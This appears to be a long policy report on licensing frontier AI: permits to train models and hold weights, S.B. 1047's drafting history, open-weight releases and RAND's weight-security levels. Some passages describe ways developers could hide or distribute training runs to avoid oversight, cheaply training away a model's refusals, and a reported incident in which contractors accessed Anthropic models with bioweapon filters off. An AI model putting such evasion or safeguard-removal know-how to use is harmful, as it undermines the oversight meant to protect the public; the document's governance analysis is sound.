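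The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told a federal agency that no method reliably determines a system's capabilities before training, and that none can rule capabilities out even after training. It quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called predicting capabilities before training a "fun guessing game".

Both could be right, because a formula can predict a model's general quality well but a particular dangerous ability badly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model has the same chance p of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the task. The model's chance of completing the task is then p^20.

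| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 93% | 23% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 98.9% | 80% |

If a forecaster expects a model to succeed at each step 95 percent of the time and is off by two points in either direction, the forecast for the whole task will be off by much more. An increase of less than four points in the per-step success rate separates a model that usually fails the task from one that reaches the 80 percent line in the 2024 act. In real tasks a model can often notice a mistake and try again, but a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure does have many steps that must all work.

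Later improvements add to the uncertainty. According to MIRI, new ways of prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding models have brought out abilities that were difficult to predict. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes or work with other models. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that it increasingly contributes to the capabilities and risks of AI systems. A forecast filed before training would therefore have to allow for techniques that haven't been invented yet.

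Forecasts can still be useful. An agency could ask developers to predict their models' scores on named tests, with a margin of error, and compare the predictions with results at several points in the training run. It would learn little from a developer's first application, but over a few models it would learn how far to trust that developer's margins. According to MIRI, no developer has a reliable theory, so an agency that required one would refuse every applicant.

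### What a training run means after reinforcement learning

Scaling laws worked as a regulatory tool because pretraining was the main source of new ability, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explicitly ties them to the period when that was true. In reinforcement learning, the model's new skills depend heavily on which problems the developer picks and how accurately software or another model grades the attempts, and regulators can't learn either from a compute budget.

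Developers rely on reinforcement learning because it can give models abilities they learn poorly from text alone. A page of mathematics usually shows the finished proof but not the failed attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work. The method suits mathematics and programming especially well because a computer can check many of the answers.

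The example company might spread this later training over a year and finish a new version every month. A permit for the first continuous run would have expired before the later training began.

One solution is to count the compute from every stage of training, as the House bill does. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), California's S.B. 53 has a similar rule. An applicant for a training permit could declare a total that includes every later stage. But a month of training on software vulnerabilities might change how dangerous a model is much more than it changes the total.

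The 2024 act tries to deal with this by requiring a new permit for new features. Thezvi asks what counts as a feature, and whether it must be part of the model. He put the text to Gemini, Google's AI model, which classed customised chatbots built entirely through scaffolding as new features, and a new button for clearing the chat history as a possible one. It did not class making the model faster or more efficient as a new feature, although thezvi considers that more relevant to safety. Gemini's answers carry no legal weight, but a company's lawyers would face the same ambiguity.

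A better trigger would be a change in the training. The permit would cover one model through all its stages, and the developer would return to the agency if it exceeded the declared compute, if a test result passed the forecast ceiling, or if it began reinforcement learning on an undeclared kind of task, such as breaking into computers. The clear-history button would not need a permit.

### Finding a run that has no permit

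A developer that trains a model without applying for a permit files no budget or forecast. The 2024 act treats this more leniently than training after a refusal, so the scheme depends on how likely the agency is to find the training run.

The agency would start with the hardware. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* observes that frontier pretraining needs scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can trace to the companies using them. The act would track "high-performance" AI hardware, a term thezvi wants the drafters to define. Hardware owners would also need the separate hardware permit, for which they must show how they will identify and control their customers, secure their systems and prevent physical theft.

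Together, these measures would give officials a list of large clusters, their owners and, through the owners, their customers, which they could compare with the list of training permits. A customer that had rented thousands of chips for three months without a permit would warrant an inspection. The hardware permit matters most where the developer owns its chips, because no cloud provider can report it.

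The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to collect the identity, business purpose, payment details and contact information of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. The operator would also have had to log the IP addresses from which the customer connected, check the information every year, and keep records of its compliance for seven years. Avin's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* goes further and would have the computing provider block a run if the customer fails the checks.

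A provider can use these records to count chips and hours, but not to tell whether the chips were training a model or serving a finished one to users. A customer could try to hide a training run by calling it a busy chatbot. Patterns of network traffic and power use might reveal the training, but the provider would have to look for them.

The definition of a large cluster leaves a wider gap. S.B. 1047 set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, with the machines joined by networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. If each chip has a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach the threshold. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would be far below it but could still finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days, if each chip sustained the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier.

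A developer could also spread one run over several sites. Jules Robins, the reader who reviewed the 2024 act alongside thezvi, thought this was one of the act's biggest failings. He pointed to a then-new Google paper as a sign that a developer might train a frontier model without gathering many specialised chips in one place, much as the SETI project used home computers to search for alien signals.

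The obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training the machines combine their results after every step, often within seconds. If the example model has 50 billion weights in total and each takes two bytes, one full exchange moves 100 gigabytes. That takes eight seconds at 100 gigabits a second and over 13 minutes at one gigabit a second, during which the chips may sit idle. Distributed methods reduce this delay by having each site train its own copy for longer and merging the copies occasionally. With a merge every six hours, a 13-minute exchange would waste less than 4 percent of the time. But the copies diverge between merges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

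Thezvi shared the worry in 2024 but expected distributed training to stay very inefficient and hard to scale to dangerous models for some time. The shift to reinforcement learning since then gives less reason to expect this. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which a machine can do alone as long as it receives updated weights now and then. A developer could pretrain at one site and collect attempts from many others. Training would then be less centralised, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* includes centralisation among the conditions that made the pretraining period easier to regulate.

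A developer that spreads out a training run still has to buy or rent the chips from someone, and an inefficient distributed run needs more chips than a normal one. The agency could no longer judge the size of a run from the size of a building. It would have to add up each customer's use across all providers, including foreign ones if they cooperated, and require reports from the small clusters that S.B. 1047's definition leaves out. The 2025 act's reports from chip wholesalers would help the agency locate the hardware, but would not show what anyone trained on it.

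### How S.B. 1047 changed

Early drafts of S.B. 1047 required developers to judge a model's danger before training it, though the bill never required permission to train. This is the closest an American legislature has come to requiring a training permit.

The April 8, 2024 version of the California bill required the developer of a covered model to assess, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included helping to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon and doing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

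Under the text, a developer could make the determination without an absolute forecast if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe, and would have no greater general capability. This test is sensible for a company that is catching up, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to compare its own with.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model. It first had to protect the weights from theft, build the ability to shut the model down and write a safety protocol, and it could not train if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It did not need government approval beforehand. The developer certified its own conclusion under penalty of perjury. An honest mistake was not a violation if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model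 until it met the other requirements.

Open-source developers objected to two parts of the April text. First, the shutdown duty covered all copies and derivative models held by "a person", which, read literally, included strangers who had downloaded the weights. Second, a modified copy still counted as a derivative of the original no matter how much training someone else had added, so the original developer might have had to guard against the dangers of what was effectively another company's model.

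The AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that favours open development, argued in a letter that a developer loses control of a model once a third party downloads it, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The objection was sound for the bill's April text. The letter was out of date by August, when THE Journal quoted it, because the Alliance also objected to a test based on "similar performance" to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and legislators had removed that test by June.

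State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that he had meant the shutdown duty to cover only models in the developer's possession and that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. He promised amendments on both points, as Transformer's *Wiener* reported. The rule for fine-tuned copies then changed three times in as many months:

| Version | When a fine-tuned copy stopped being a derivative |
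|---|---|
| April 8 | Never; only an "entirely independently trained" model was outside the definition |
| June 5 | When fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original's training compute |
| Committee amendments, June 18 | When fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| August | When fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million |

The 25 percent rule required the first developer to give others enough information to work out whether they had exceeded the limit. Thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, summarized this as telling people the FLOP count so that they could divide it by four. The rule also produced an odd result for large models. If the original took 10^27 FLOP, another company could add 2 × 10^26, twice the bill's threshold for a covered model, and the result would still count as a derivative. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy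 and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) solved that problem by using a fixed figure.

The $10 million condition reassured small firms, but it would probably have changed little at first. At the prices assumed for the example model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million, so the compute threshold alone would have exempted anyone spending less than that. The dollar threshold would have started to matter once computing became about four times cheaper. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the August version also did not require developers to shut down published copies outside their control.

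The committee also removed the safety determination, by then called a "limited duty exemption". Every developer of a covered model would have had to write a protocol and secure the model before training, then assess the finished model before using or releasing it. In effect, legislators kept the precautions before training but moved the judgement about danger to after training, when developers would have a model to test. The committee insisted that the bill was not a licensing regime.

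Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the August amendments were more about optics than substance and did little for academic institutions and open-source communities. He had a point about the publishers of large open models. They no longer had to shut down other people's copies, but before release they still had to take reasonable care that modified copies below the threshold would not cause a catastrophe.

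After the veto, California kept little of this. The successor bill that became S.B. 53 would require companies to disclose whether they can shut down a model under their control, but not to have that ability, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. According to a later analysis by the same committee, the bill would have companies explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without requiring them to meet a particular standard.

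### Three kinds of developer

An open-weight laboratory could satisfy most of the 2024 act's training criteria. During the run it keeps its weights private, like any other company, and it can halt training, notify the government and guard against intruders. It would have to stop publishing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, because each one would give outsiders the model before officials had seen the final results. The forecast is harder because the laboratory must predict what the model will be able to do after other people have modified it. S.B. 1047's April text explicitly required tests to account for such modifications by experts.

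Most universities would never apply for permission to train a model from scratch. At the example's prices, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, and a project that uses less compute starts with no duties. But research on other people's models can require a permit, because the act makes it a misdemeanour to use or improve a frontier model without one. A professor who downloaded a high-concern model and trained away its refusals to study its safeguards would need permission. The professor would pay no fee but would still face the 60-day wait and the panel of judges. A standing research permit covering a named laboratory and a range of experiments would suit this work better.

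A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its help desk would have had no duties under the August version of S.B. 1047. Thezvi reads the 2024 act as requiring a permit to fine-tune a high-concern model, though he thinks the drafters may have meant the two-page fast-track form mainly for small jobs like this. He can see the argument for exempting someone who adapts a large model to run a recommendation engine. Thousands of firms do similar work, and panels of three judges could not give each one real attention. Exempting fine-tuning below a fixed amount of compute would remove most of that workload. It would also exempt the training that strips out a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, so the agency would have to address that danger when deciding whether to allow publication.

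### Whether to act this early

The argument for a training permit is that some harm can happen before deployment, and a permit that applied only to release would not cover it. Someone could steal the weights at any time after training starts. A company can also use a model internally, to write code or run experiments, months before it offers the model to customers. The California committee recognized this, and its version of S.B. 1047 required an assessment before a developer used a covered model as well as before it released one.

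Refusing a permit before a $140 million training run also saves the company most of that money. Once the company has spent it, it will press officials hard to reverse a refusal. Thezvi, discussing deployment, notes that a developer might build an expensive system and then be unable to release it for reasons it could not have foreseen.

However, a model's capabilities are hard to predict before training, and several proposals would require less before training and more afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) requires registration before training for systems showing early signs of dangerous capabilities, but requires safety audits only for deployment. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers make the weights widely available. According to the Institute for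 Security and Technology, Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail tests.

States may also lose the option of requiring a permit to train a model. A 2026 draft federal bill would override state laws that regulate the development of frontier models, including training requirements, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

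The risks of theft and internal use strongly justify only part of the permit. Officials can require developers to guard the weights, declare a budget, test the model during the run and have a plan to halt it, all without forecasting the model's capabilities. They need a forecast only to refuse a run because of its expected capabilities, and the evidence for such forecasts is too weak to justify many refusals. An agency would do better to refuse applicants that lack these precautions and use forecasts to decide how often to test.

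Before it pays for a training run, an open-weight laboratory needs to know whether it will be able to publish the weights. Under the 2024 act, it could receive a permit to train, finish the run, and then learn that the weights must stay private.

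## The permit to hold model weights

Under the 2024 model act, a laboratory with permission to train a high-concern model would still need a separate permit to hold the weights. California's S.B. 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, already lists a developer's storage of a frontier model among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk, along with development, use and deployment. That law concerns only developers, but a possession permit would apply to anyone who has the weights, so a law that requires one has to define possession.

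### Who possesses a file

Possession generally means custody or control. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives this definition for a new British offence of possessing certain pornographic images. The same person usually has both custody and control of a gun, but when a file is stored on rented computers, the cloud company owns the disks and its customer decides what happens to the data.

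A workable definition would be that a person possesses weights if they know the weights are there and can make a usable copy or order someone else to make one. Someone who only sends questions to a hosted model and gets answers back would not possess its weights.

The developer possesses the weights from the first step of training, so it needs the possession permit by the time the run starts. But the weights change at every step, and the 2024 act's permit covers one set of weights. If the company in the earlier example saved a copy every hour of its 87-day run, it would have nearly 2,100 sets. To avoid issuing a permit for each set, officials would have to issue one for the whole run.

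They would also need a grace period for a model that unexpectedly becomes high-concern during training. Under US rules on dangerous pathogens, a clinical laboratory that finds a listed germ in a patient's sample must report it, and normally has seven days to destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory. A developer would need a similar period to secure the weights and apply for a permit, since deleting them would waste an $8 million training run.

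A cloud company that sells access to a model needs a permit, because it can copy the weights whenever it likes. A host that only rents out machines should need one only if it could copy the tenant's weights. It can't make a usable copy if the tenant encrypts the weights and only a chip that shuts out the machine's owner can decrypt them, so in that case only the tenant should need a permit. In an ordinary rental, the host's administrators could probably copy the weights, so the host should need a permit too. It would already have to apply for a hardware permit, so the agency could handle the two applications together.

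An employee should not need a separate permit to work on the employer's copy, but the employer should have to tell the agency who has access. Similarly, under the US pathogen rules, the laboratory registers and the FBI checks each person who will have access. The employer's permit would no longer cover an engineer who copies the weights to a personal drive.

A bank that runs a private copy of a model on its own servers possesses the weights, even if its contract forbids changes to them. The same reasoning could cover the owner of a phone with a model stored on it, a form of distribution that Ball lists separately in his draft statute. A test based on usable copies exempts phone owners who can't extract the weights. Otherwise, millions of phone owners might need a permit.

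A mirror site, which stores a copy of somebody else's file and offers it for download, possesses the weights even if it never runs the model. File-sharing networks complicate this because each participant may store and share only some pieces of the file. If the law counted only complete files, two people could avoid the permit requirement by keeping half each. The law should therefore count a partial file when its holder is cooperating with others to supply the rest.

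A permit for one exact set of weights wouldn't cover altered copies, including the developer's own compressed version. Engineers often compress a model by rounding its weights, which changes nearly every number in the file but leaves the model's behavior much the same. Rounding each of the example model's weights from two bytes to half a byte shrinks the file from 100 gigabytes to about 25.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and engineers can store the changes as a small separate file that does nothing without the original. A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature counts the theft or accidental release of either the original model's weights or a derivative's as a safety incident. A possession permit should also cover derivatives that its holder makes, and require a new application only when a change could make the model more dangerous. Training away a model's refusals would require a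 new application, but rounding its weights ordinarily would not. A distilled model has its own weights, so it should count as a new model and need a permit only if it is high-concern.

### What the 2024 act would require

According to thezvi, the agency would score an application to hold weights on four factors: whether the holder knows its customers' real identities, whether it can prevent theft, whether it limits access to people with the proper permits, and how dangerous the weights are. Officials would weigh these factors, so the act would not flatly require a holder to identify every customer or turn away everyone without a permit.

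Thezvi thinks it makes sense to score holders on theft and access. He suspects that checking customers belongs under deployment, unless "customer" means a company that receives the weights to deploy them. A developer could easily check the identities of five cloud companies, but a popular chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users.

The access factor also does not settle which permit a recipient needs. A company that receives the file and serves the model to the public would seemingly need both a permit to hold the weights and a permit to deploy the model. The bank with a private copy would need the permit to hold the weights, and probably the deployment permit too if its staff used the model.

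The penalty for holding model weights without a permit is unclear if the holder never uses them. An archive that stored weights without the required permit but never ran them might not be committing the act's misdemeanour, which covers using or improving a model. The drafters should either make unlicensed possession an offence or explain what other consequence the archive would face.

The act's grandfather clause, which exempts existing systems, could protect the model itself or only the people who already have it. If it protects the model, a newcomer could download the weights ten years later without a permit. If it protects only existing holders, each would have to prove when they obtained the weights, and anyone can change the date on a file. Thezvi's summary refers to existing systems, which suggests that the clause protects the model.

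That reading is easier to administer, but it creates a problem with derivatives. Someone could fine-tune an exempt model until it can help with a cyberattack that the original could not. If the exemption covers every descendant, the dangerous new model is also exempt because the original was old. If it covers only the original weights, a user who makes a harmless adjustment may lose the exemption. Here too, the law should require a new permit only when a change could make the model more dangerous.

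### Why publication would become unlawful

Suppose the example model is high-concern, the law does not exempt recipients, and the developer, which holds every permit, puts the weights on a public website.

1. Each download creates another copy, on a computer that the downloader controls.
2. The downloader now possesses the weights and needs a permit for them.
3. The developer's permit does not help, because it covers only the developer's possession.
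4. To avoid supplying people who cannot lawfully hold the file, the developer must check for a permit before every download.

A website that checks permits could distribute weights to approved recipients but not to the public, and those recipients couldn't repost the file. Publishing weights to the public would therefore be unlawful in practice, even though no clause of the act bans it.

The agency could use its discretion to give the developer a possession permit despite a low score for limiting access, but the people who downloaded the weights would still need their own permits.

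The drafters seem to have expected some open releases, since they told officials not to reject open-source systems automatically. Approving an open release is useful only if the approval covers the recipients. The deployment permit might cover them, because it names a set of users, and thezvi would like developers to be able to request a very broad set. But permission to use a model may not include permission to hold its weights. The act should state whether recipients of an approved release may lawfully keep their copies.

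Requiring everyone to apply separately would be unworkable for a popular model. Developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). If a panel of three judges decided one application every working day, or about 250 a year, deciding one for each of these sets of weights, at least 338,000 in total, would take more than 4,000 judges a full year. Most of the derivatives would not be high-concern, but each may have many holders.

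### Exemptions for recipients

The simplest exemption would cover everyone who receives weights from an officially approved release. Open publication would be possible again, and the possession permit would still protect weights that a developer keeps private. But the government would give up control over later holders. If officials discovered a danger after release, they would have no individual permits to suspend.

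A general licence would keep some of that control. It gives everyone in a defined group permission without requiring them to apply, as long as they follow certain conditions. US nuclear regulators use general licences for some small radioactive sources. For model weights, the conditions might forbid removing safeguards through further training or hosting the model for strangers. Officials could punish a holder who broke the conditions, but they wouldn't know who the holders were unless the licence also required registration. Even then, someone planning an attack would be very unlikely to register.

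Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes keeping lower-risk models broadly available. Models that could, for instance, help design biological weapons would be available only to vetted researchers, who need all the components for their work. Independent overseers would check the developer's risk assessment. This would preserve much of the scientific value of open weights, but a start-up could not build a product on a restricted model.

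Each additional researcher who holds a copy of the weights makes a leak more likely. Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n holders that year is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10 percent for ten holders and about 63 percent for a hundred. The real chance per holder may be much lower, but a single leak is enough to put the weights in circulation. Researchers who run their experiments on the developer's computers, with deep access to the model but no copy of the weights, don't add to this risk in the same way.

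Lawmakers could instead base exemptions on how safe models have proved to be. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes graded openness, in which release decisions would depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the risk, so that developers could share more capable models under the right conditions. This would work well for models that are less dangerous than their compute suggests. It would not help with models that officials still consider high-concern after testing, and a mistake in the tests could not be corrected once the weights were released.

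An exemption could also be based on time. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively more people while it evaluates the risks. The first recipients could need permits, and the requirement could end after a year without trouble. The public would get the model late, and a year without trouble among approved users might be weak evidence of how everyone else would use it.

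Finally, the law could exempt all published weights. According to Just Security, the Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion took this approach to exports, applying its controls on weights only to closed models. If a possession law did the same, a developer could escape the permit requirement by publishing the weights. The exemption would also have to exclude stolen weights, or a thief could make everyone's possession lawful by posting them online. An exemption for approved releases avoids both problems, so it is the best of these options for weights that officials are willing to see published.

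### Nuclear material, pathogens and illegal image generators

Governments already require permission to possess some dangerous things. RAND has studied the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries for lessons on enforcing security standards at AI developers. Two American regimes have the structure drafters of a possession permit seem to want.

The first covers special nuclear material, which is plutonium and uranium enriched in isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction. The Atomic Energy Act and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules generally require a licence to possess it. Before transferring any of it, a licensee must verify that the recipient's licence covers the type, form and quantity.

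The required protection depends on the amount. The strictest tier starts at 5,000 grams under this formula:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only if the uranium containing it is enriched to at least 20 percent. Two kilograms of plutonium are enough to reach the tier. A formula based on quantity makes sense for these materials because a gram of plutonium is far too little for a bomb. Model weights have no equivalent threshold, because one copy of the file can be turned into a million.

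Nuclear licensees also have to account for their material. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium from a vault, an inspection can reveal the loss. Someone who steals model weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The holder has to detect the copying as it happens.

Dangerous pathogens are a closer match, because someone with a small sample can grow more. The US Select Agent Regulations list germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. Laboratories must register to possess them, and officials must authorise any transfer before shipment. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without the required registration can bring up to five years in prison.

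When Congress expanded these rules in 2002, it gave existing holders 90 days to notify the government instead of exempting them. This was feasible because the holders were mostly laboratories with freezers, staff and addresses, whereas anyone can keep a weights file on a drive.

Growing a pathogen takes skill and equipment, and unlike model weights, a pathogen can't be sent electronically. The closest biological equivalent of a weights file is probably a digital copy of a pathogen's genome sequence. The American rules cover some genetic material that could produce a listed virus, but they don't require a permit to download the virus's sequence, and scientists have published many such sequences. Requiring a permit to possess weights would therefore restrict information in a way that the pathogen rules do not, which raises the constitutional question of whether weights are speech.

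Britain has gone further by banning some model weights. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, subject to limited exceptions and defences, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. The section covers programs, electronic information and services, so a set of weights can be a generator. One defence protects people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

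Parliament has passed the offence, but it may not yet be in force. The act received royal assent on April 29, 2026, and Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences* explains that some offences were already in force, others began on June 29, and many still needed regulations to bring them into force. The government's factsheet describes the generator offence in the future tense. A prosecutor would have to confirm that section 72 was in force before charging anyone under it.

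The offence targets tools made or adapted for creating abuse images. These tools have almost no legitimate use, so Parliament could ban them outright without deciding which businesses deserve a permit. A general-purpose model may be able to help with a crime, but most of its users want help with code or homework. Parliament's ban on "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of people, is narrower. Mondaq lists making, adapting and supplying them as offences, but not possessing them.

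From November 6, 2026, the same act bans possession of certain pornographic images in England and Wales, with no grandfathering for images that people obtained lawfully before that date. The Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*, so people must delete the files, including copies in cloud storage. Someone who received an image without asking for it has a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

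A weights law could work the same way, with a deadline for existing holders to delete the weights or get a permit. But a company may have built its customer service on the model and would need time to replace it. The agency also couldn't verify deletion, because a holder could keep a copy on another drive.

### Senator Hawley's bill and the right to download

In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. Just Security describes it as a ban on importing AI models from China and exporting AI models to China, including open-source models. Critics claimed that Americans could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek. AI Frontiers also warns that proposals in Congress would criminalise uploading and even downloading open models, though it does not name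 Hawley's bill.

The claim was plausible, but it depended on what "import" means. The bill would have prohibited importing AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, with penalties drawn from US export law, under which a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Someone in the US who knowingly downloads R1 from a server in China has arguably imported Chinese technology.

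The case is weaker if the file comes from an American mirror site, because the download never crosses a border. An import ban also wouldn't normally criminalise keeping a copy downloaded before the law took effect. The ban would have made some downloads an offence without banning possession in general.

The export half of the bill was a more direct threat to American publishers. Posting weights publicly also makes them available to people in China. To comply, a developer would have to identify its downloaders and stop them from passing the file on, the same obstacle that a possession permit creates. Just Security argues that such identity checks would destroy the core of open access, and that people could still get around them through theft or intermediaries. Congress has not enacted the bill.

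### Copies already in circulation

The government can withdraw a closed model by acting against a few companies. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress. If Anthropic had published the models' weights a month earlier, the same controls could have shut down its official service but not removed the copies others had already downloaded.

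Officials would have to start with large hosting sites, which can remove a file and block new uploads of it. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so a compressed or fine-tuned version would not match. The site could instead check whether the weights are similar to the original's, but this takes more work and fails if the uploader has encrypted them.

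Removing a model from the main sites would still reduce its use, because many people would not look elsewhere and businesses would avoid software that their lawyers couldn't approve. But removal would be a large job. Legal 500's *New Pornography Laws* (2026) predicts that removing newly banned material from mainstream pornography sites, which are easy to find, will be a substantial undertaking because the material is so widely available.

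Copies on private drives are much harder to reach. At one gigabit a second, the compressed example file takes less than four minutes to send. If every holder gave a copy to one new person each day, a single file would become over a million copies in 20 days. Foreign websites could keep offering it after American ones stopped. The President's emergency power to seize weights under the 2024 act would work against a company's only copy, but not against a million copies in unknown places.

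Running a model is somewhat easier to detect than storing it. Serving a large model to thousands of people takes many chips, and the hardware records that help officials find unapproved training could also help them find this use. But the compressed example model would fit in the memory of one high-end consumer graphics card, so a person could run it at home without creating any records at a cloud company. The largest frontier models need much more hardware, at least until someone makes a smaller version.

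Enforcement would also tend to catch the wrong people. A university researcher who downloads the weights will publish a paper about them, and a start-up will advertise its product, but somebody planning a cyberattack will do neither. If police found the weights while investigating that person for something else, a possession offence would give prosecutors an additional charge. That has some value, but the suspect would already have attracted attention.

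A possession permit is useful mainly for weights that have never been public. Only a few companies and their hosting providers hold such weights, so officials can identify the holders, inspect them and approve transfers. Once weights are published, requiring every holder to have a permit would burden law-abiding users and leave most of the danger in place. If officials think a model is too dangerous for the public to possess, they have to keep its weights from being released or stolen.

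## What security the holder of weights would have to show

Under the 2024 model act, an agency would score anyone who applies to hold weights on how well they can prevent theft. To do that, it would need a way to judge how well a set of defences works, and against which attackers.

### What a thief gains

Stealing a model's weights is much cheaper than training a model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's design, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

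Theft also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. As with published weights, the developer can't cut off access or stop anyone from training away the model's refusals. A thief can also leave out safeguards that are separate programs, such as the classifiers Anthropic runs alongside Claude Opus 4, which read requests and answers and block a narrow class of information about weapons. The thief could deploy the model even if officials had refused permission.

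Weights have leaked for at least one model, and arguably two, that was among the most capable of its time. RAND cites press reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could reach a company's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should withstand.

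| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; outside review |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
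| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outbound data built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A layer counts as independent if it should still hold when all the others have failed.

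The specialists largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. An agency that required SL4 would therefore rely on disputed judgements about what the extra measures achieve.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Until somebody builds a system that meets SL5, a permit that required it would amount to a ban on holding the model.

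### What the laboratories claim

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, staff devices run only approved software, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. This level of security is close to SL3, but Anthropic uses its own scale and said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

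Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic itself judges whether its weights are "highly protected" against such attackers. Its 2026 policy requires protection against insiders. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, with SL4 as the reference point. Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review its regular risk reports.

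Outside reviews have so far concentrated on subjects other than weight security. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about models automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That report covers weight security in about two pages of an appendix. The trust that oversees Anthropic had not requested an external review of the August report, though it had the power to, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This does not show that the security is poor, but METR's finding is a good reason not to grant a permit based on a company's own report alone.

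*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that a laboratory's weights are no more secure than the computing providers that host them. It claims that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at those providers and probably could not. The post is an outsider's inference, but its general point is sound, so an agency should inspect the providers as well as the laboratory.

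Unauthorised access can last for weeks. In 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, but the route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

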